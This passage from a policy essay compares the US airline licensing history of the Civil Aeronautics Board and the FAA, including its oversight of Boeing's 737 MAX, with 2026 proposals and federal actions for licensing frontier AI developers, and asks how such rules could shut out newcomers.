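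A shortage of inspectors does not always hurt newcomers, though. GAO's *Aviation Safety*, a 1987 report with the same main title as the later one, found that the FAA had cut its inspection force by 250 between 1981 and 1983. The FAA gave priority to certifying new airlines, and inspections of existing ones suffered. At a hearing reported by the Los Angeles Times (1986), Congressman Norman Mineta said the result may have been "de facto deregulation of aviation safety itself".

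The fitness review also gives competitors information. Applications are public and must name the airline's managers and forecast its expenses. An applicant can ask the Department of Transportation to keep its planned routes and fares confidential, but the Department warns that this may significantly slow the application. Established airlines can therefore learn something about a newcomer before it sells a ticket, much as Chicago's airlines did when Midway applied to the Board. The limits on fleet size can also slow a successful newcomer's growth, although ValuJet's rapid expansion shows why the Department might want them.

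These costs probably discourage some good companies, though nobody has counted the ones that never applied. They are still a much smaller barrier than the need test was, because a company can raise more money, hire better managers or rewrite its manuals, but it could do very little about a finding that the public already had enough airlines.

### Leniency towards Boeing

A safety regulator can also fail by trusting an established company too much. The FAA certifies airlines and approves the design of each new type of airliner, and it has long let manufacturers' employees do some of the design approval work on its behalf. Boeing employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017. The aircraft's new software could push its nose down in response to a faulty reading from a single sensor. This contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March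 2019, which killed 346 people. In its final report in September 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure called the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient". It found that Boeing had withheld important information about the software, and that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash.

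Delegation is practical because Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than the FAA's do, and the FAA could not easily hire enough people to replace them. But it leaves the regulator dependent on the company for information and labour. The favour Boeing received differed from the one the Board gave the trunk carriers, because the FAA did not turn away a rival manufacturer to protect Boeing. The people the FAA failed were the passengers and crew who died. Congress tightened the system in December 2020, partly by requiring the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it at large manufacturers.

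## What the case implies for licensing frontier AI developers

Since 2023, politicians, researchers and some AI companies have proposed licences for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of these proposals resemble the FAA's safety certificate more than the Board's route certificate, because permission would depend on whether a model is dangerous, regardless of how many similar models people can already use. The Board's history helps in judging them because it shows which parts of a licensing law kept competent applicants out.

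Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. The psychologist Gary Marcus asked there for a safety review before wide release, like the one for new medicines. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a plan for an independent licensing body that September. Researchers led by Robert Trager suggested an international version the same year. A new organisation would certify countries whose rules met a common standard, and those countries would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries.

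A licence makes an activity illegal until the government allows it. An audit or a reporting duty lets a company go ahead but requires it to show outsiders its work, and a company can leave a voluntary agreement. Some recent bills fall between a licence and an audit: a company could release a model without asking, but the government could block it. For a newcomer, these approaches differ in who has to prove the case and who loses from delay. In 1978 Congress moved the burden of proof to a new airline's opponents, so weak evidence about a route began to help applicants instead of hurting them.

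### The law in December 2026

Federal law does not require a licence to train or release a frontier model, and Congress has passed none of the bills that would regulate such models. *United States*, Tam's legal summary from November 2026, describes several state laws that go further, though none requires a licence. California has required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require a yearly independent audit from 2028. Connecticut's law is narrower and mainly protects employees who report risks.

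The European Union's AI Act also imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models instead of requiring licences. Since August 2026, regulators have been able to fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026).

Under President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore can't use that section to create a licence. But this wording does not forbid a licence under some other law, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers.

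The order instead set up a voluntary scheme in which a developer can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called this the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release.

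### Approval without a licensing law

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which made them unavailable to the public. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the company had to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The administration approved a broad release in early July.

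The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to a licensing system that no law established. In August the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework but did not publish it. The Center is a progressive think tank that distrusts the administration, though it accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate. Its description seems fair for OpenAI, because a company that has just seen a competitor lose its main products will not treat a request as optional. It's less clear that the government would or could do the same to every developer.

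This arrangement is in one way worse for a newcomer than the Board's. The Board published its reasons, so World Airways could persuade a court in 1976 that one of them was wrong. Members of Congress had to write to the Commerce Department to ask what standards and evidence it had used against Anthropic, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo. In August a group of senators asked for a process set by statute, arguing that clear standards would strengthen national security by preserving the incentive to build and use American models (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

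The other main federal measure is the accord that Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed in September. It is voluntary and largely concerns internal and external auditors, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. The White House has since given developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

### Bills before Congress

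Several members of Congress want to replace these arrangements with a statute. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). More detailed bills followed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026) compares three of them: MONITOR, SAFE and FRONTIER. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to stop dangerous models, but only MONITOR, from Senator Adam Schiff, would create a full licensing system.

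| Proposal | Permission before release | Who tests the model | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Required | Independent organisations | Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The model must meet government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary |
| FRONTIER Act | Not required | Independent organisations | Commerce Secretary |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not required | No testing system described | Homeland Security Department |
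| National AI Charter (outline) | Required for high-risk systems, and the company needs a charter | Government laboratories | Federal safety inspectors |
| Anthropic's draft | Not required | Registered outside evaluators | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains that under FRONTIER the government would license the testers, not the developers. Testing could still become a bottleneck. If the government licensed only three testing organisations and the large developers booked most of their time, a new developer would have to wait to be tested, even though nobody had refused it permission to enter the market.

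Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter plan is the only one in the table that would require companies to have a license simply to be in the AI business. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would approve the rest. A successful newcomer would therefore need a vote in Congress at about the time it became large enough to worry its competitors. Jayapal wants to weaken the largest technology companies, but members of Congress could vote for any reason, including the number of jobs an established company provides in their districts. The Board at least had to license an applicant that met the two tests in the 1938 Act.

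Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that voters seem to want action on AI, but that the form of that action is still unclear.

### Would licensing protect established developers?

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that AI safety rules are likely to help the companies already in the lead. It uses a theory named after two groups that supported bans on selling alcohol, bootleggers for profit and Baptists on principle. In AI, the people campaigning on principle are those worried about safety. Large developers can support the same rules because the cost of complying falls more heavily on small competitors. Large developers also know more about their models than the regulator does and have already paid for lobbyists, while companies that don't exist yet have nobody to represent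 them.

The Board's hearings support that last point, since the Board heard from airlines that might lose passengers but not from the people who would have flown at lower fares. R Street draws on Stigler's theory of capture but doesn't mention the Board, so the comparison with airline licensing that follows is not R Street's.

R Street also describes what could be lost by closing entry. It reports that the lead in AI has passed among five or six companies, with about ten others close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices have fallen roughly 80 percent since 2023. A regulator that had frozen the list of developers a few years ago might have prevented much of that gain, just as passengers on Board-regulated airlines went without the low fares that Southwest and PSA offered.

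People who study AI policy often worry about the opposite problem. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities and advocacy groups. None of the experts they approached worked for a company developing general-purpose models. Most of those interviewed were concerned that industry influence would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that stressed some goals at the expense of others. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies and rules that moved duties from developers to the businesses using their models. Most didn't think capture had already happened.

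The study interviewed seventeen people, chosen partly for convenience, so it can't show what experts in general think, and the interviews took place before governments had blocked any frontier model. Its definition of capture is more useful. Under that definition, a policy must harm the public and result from industry influence. The Board's closed list of trunk carriers clearly harmed the public, but industry influence is harder to establish because the Board's members seem to have believed in managed competition from the start. An AI regulator could therefore protect established developers without being captured, if its law or its members' beliefs led it to think that the country had enough developers.

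The companies' own requests are mixed evidence. Altman requested a licensing agency in 2023, when OpenAI was in the lead, which fits R Street's account. But in October 2026 Anthropic was privately offering Congress a bill that didn't require licences. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only by persuading a judge that the model posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER, according to CNA. A company that expected strict rules to shut out its competitors would have had reason to ask for a stricter bill.

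In a letter to senators that ARI (2026) published, more than a dozen advocacy groups want the government, not the companies, to set binding standards. R Street would rather rely on insurers, industry bodies and private certifiers, which can adapt faster and compete with one another. But private bodies can exclude newcomers, and the airlines' own agreements to limit competition were one reason the 1938 Act needed an antitrust exemption. Insurance is also limited, because a developer worth $5 billion whose model could do $500 billion of damage has little financial reason to insure against the other $495 billion.

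### The Board's powers and the AI proposals

The next table compares current AI proposals with the features of airline regulation that affected newcomers. "None described" means the summaries by Hashim and colleagues, Broadband Breakfast and Baker Botts mention no such rule. These summaries are short, and the full bills could contain rules they omit.

| Feature | The Board | AI proposals and current practice |
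|---|---|---|
| Need test | Applicants had to prove that the public required their service | None described |
| Grandfathering | Airlines already flying in 1938 kept their routes | None described, though most of SAFE would take effect only after 18 months |
| Rivals' right to object | Existing airlines could oppose an application at a hearing | None described |
| Deadlines | The Board controlled its own calendar | No deadline for approval described |
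| Duty to promote the industry | Part of the 1938 Act | MONITOR, SAFE and FRONTIER would use the Commerce Department, which also promotes business |
| Prices and mergers | The Board controlled both | No price control described; the charter plan would restrict ownership and lines of business |
| Subsidy | Mail pay depended partly on an airline's needs | None described; the charter plan would charge fees |
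| Unlicensed comparison | Airlines in California and Texas | Foreign developers and companies too small for the rules to cover |

MONITOR would require prior approval, which was the source of the Board's power, but apparently not the test of need that the Board used to keep new airlines out. FRONTIER, the AI Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's draft would require neither. SAFE does not call its standards a licence, but they would work like one, and the bill would give the regulator some control over how fast companies grow. The charter plan is closest in scope to the 1938 Act, although its powers would serve to separate companies, whereas the Board often let them combine.

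Mail pay gave the Board a financial reason to refuse newcomers. None of the AI proposals in the table includes a subsidy, so none would give a regulator that reason. A regulator could still gain a reason to refuse newcomers if the government bought shares in a frontier developer or came to depend on one for defence, because a newcomer could then reduce the value of something the government owned or needed.

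It would also be harder to tell whether an AI licence was doing harm. PSA flew under the same federal safety rules as the trunk carriers, so its low fares showed the effect of economic regulation. A cheap Chinese model might come from a company that follows different safety rules, pays less for electricity or receives state help, so nobody could say how much of the price difference came from American licensing.

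### How a safety test could turn into a need test

The Board usually rejected applicants on the ground that other airlines already provided the service. A regulator that judges only safety can't use that ground, which caused most of the harm. But safety can also be a reason to limit the number of developers. With fewer developers, a thief would have fewer places to steal a dangerous model from, companies would feel less pressure to race, and the government would have fewer companies to watch. An international agreement might license four developers worldwide for these reasons.

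A fifth company could then meet every standard the other four had met and still be refused. That would bring back the need test, with safety replacing sound economic conditions. If the regulator chose among applicants by their record of handling dangerous models safely, a newcomer would have no record. Dixie Airlines was in that position in 1941, when the Board preferred an airline with experience that Dixie could gain only by getting the licence.

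Limits on growth can have a similar effect. According to Hashim and colleagues, SAFE would let the government limit how quickly capabilities grow or what goes into developing a model, which presumably includes computing power. The effect on newcomers depends on how the regulator writes the limit. Suppose an established company starts with 1,000 units of computing power and a newcomer with 100, and the regulator lets each increase its computing power by 50 percent a year.

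| | Established company | Newcomer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| After one year | 1,500 | 150 | 1,350 |
| After three years | 3,375 | 338 | 3,037 |

If each company may grow by only half its current size each year, the newcomer never gets beyond a tenth of its competitor's size, and a company starting from nothing cannot grow at all. A single ceiling of 1,500 units for everyone would slow the leader just as much in the first year and let the newcomer catch up. The ban on superintelligent AI that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders propose would also apply to all developers equally. Slowing AI down therefore does not have to protect the leading companies, but a limit based on what each company already has would work much like the grandfather clause of 1938.

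Vague standards can exclude companies even if the law sets no limit on how many may operate. When the Board rejected North American in the 1950s, it needed only to doubt that the company was "willing" to obey the rules. An AI regulator deciding whether a model is "unacceptably dangerous" would have at least as much room for judgement. Inspectors can check an aircraft's brakes against a manual, but researchers still disagree about how to measure whether a model will follow instructions once it is in use.

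A new airline also had an advantage over a new AI developer because it could buy a Boeing 727, whose design the FAA had already approved. It then had to show only that it could operate the aircraft safely. A frontier developer designs its own product and would need approval again for each important new model. Delay would also do the developer more harm because a model, unlike an aircraft, may be obsolete after waiting a year for approval.

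The airline record is weaker evidence for the benefits of open entry when the possible harm is very large. The new jet airlines of the early 1980s were more dangerous than the established ones but made few of the flights, which limited the harm they could do. A small market share does not limit the harm from an AI developer in the same way, because if its model helped someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims would probably never have used the model. A crash is also local, and investigators can learn from it before the next one. Unlike AI regulators, the regulators who opened the airline market knew roughly how bad a mistake could be.

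### What approval would cost a small developer

Even a fair licensing test can keep companies out if meeting it involves high fixed costs. In a hypothetical scheme, testing, security and paperwork cost $20 million per model, however many customers the developer has. Approval takes three months, during which the developer pays for staff and computers it can't fully use.

| Invented figures | Small developer | Large developer |
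|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $100 million | $20 billion |
| Testing, security and paperwork | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cost of waiting three months | $30 million | $300 million |
| Total | $50 million | $320 million |
| Total as a share of revenue | 50% | 1.6% |

The large developer pays six times as much but hardly notices, and it can keep selling its previous model while it waits. For the small developer, waiting costs more than the tests, so a regulator that wanted to help newcomers could do more in this case by halving the delay (saving $15 million) than by halving the price of the tests (saving $10 million).

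The example overstates the problem for companies at the frontier. A developer that already spends $1 billion a year on research could absorb another $50 million a year, and the price of chips and computing would keep out far more companies than the licence would. The rules would do the most damage if they also covered companies well behind the frontier, whose models pose less risk and whose budgets are much smaller.

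### Safeguards the airline record supports

Objective criteria have the strongest support. A would-be airline can work towards today's fitness rules, but it could do little to satisfy the Board's need test. Anthropic's draft comes nearest to this standard because it names the kinds of harm that count and how large they must be, though someone would still have to forecast whether a model will cause them. The classified test in Trump's order is much worse for applicants, because a developer can't easily prepare for a standard it can't see. Keeping some test questions secret makes sense, since a developer could train its model to pass them, but the regulator could still publish the required score and its reasons for each refusal. Applicants could then cite these in court, and the Center for American Progress wants court review of any restriction.

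Deadlines would have helped TWA in the Denver case and the companies whose applications the Board shelved in the early 1970s. President Ford's bill would have enforced them by granting the route automatically, which was sensible because a mistaken approval would at worst have added an unnecessary flight. Automatically approving an AI model before testing was finished could be dangerous, and the FAA does not give an airline a safety certificate because its inspectors are late. An AI regulator that missed a deadline could instead have to explain the delay to a court, where an applicant could also challenge a failure to respond. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. That would set a minimum delay for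 the company without limiting how long the regulator could take.

Size thresholds would spare small developers the costs in the example above, and most of the bills seem to include one. Commuter airlines flourished under the Board's exemption for small aircraft, but its size limit kept Federal Express from using larger ones. AI companies could likewise keep a model just under the threshold, or split up a business to stay below it.

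What a law measures matters too. FRONTIER's original test covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Anthropic's draft would cover only developers of very large models that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply if training cost more than $100 million and the operator had earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A newcomer's first model would therefore escape that law for at least a year, however dangerous it was. The law would also miss any model a company had not released, including the one behind the breach at Hugging Face just before the bill. Commuter airlines were exempt from the need test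 but still had to hold a safety certificate, which suggests exempting small AI developers from the fees and paperwork but not from the tests for the worst dangers.

There is also strong support for separating safety powers from economic ones. Because the FAA had its own staff and issued its own certificate, Congress could abolish the Board without changing safety regulation. An AI safety agency with no power over prices or mergers and no duty to keep developers profitable would have less reason to care how a newcomer affected them. By this standard, the Commerce Department is an awkward place to put the regulator. Separation doesn't guarantee strict oversight, though. The FAA was too lenient with Boeing even though it had no economic licence to protect. Separation could also become hard to maintain if the government wanted developers to slow down together. Competitors who agree to hold back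 their products risk breaking antitrust law, so they might ask for an exemption like the one in the 1938 Act, and whoever granted it would be deciding how much the companies should compete.

The airline record favours putting an expiry date on the law rather than on each company's licence. The Board's power over entry had no end date until Congress set one in the 1978 Act, which left the safety certificate in place. An AI law could likewise let any power to limit the number or growth of developers lapse unless Congress renewed it, while keeping the safety test. A House draft in June 2026 used an expiry date for a different purpose. Its ban on certain state AI laws would have lasted three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

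Licences that expire are riskier for small companies. The feeder airlines found it hard to borrow long-term until Congress made their temporary certificates permanent. Jayapal's charters would last ten years, which is long enough to raise money. But every large developer would still have to return to Congress for permission to stay in business, and the established companies would have the most experience of doing so.
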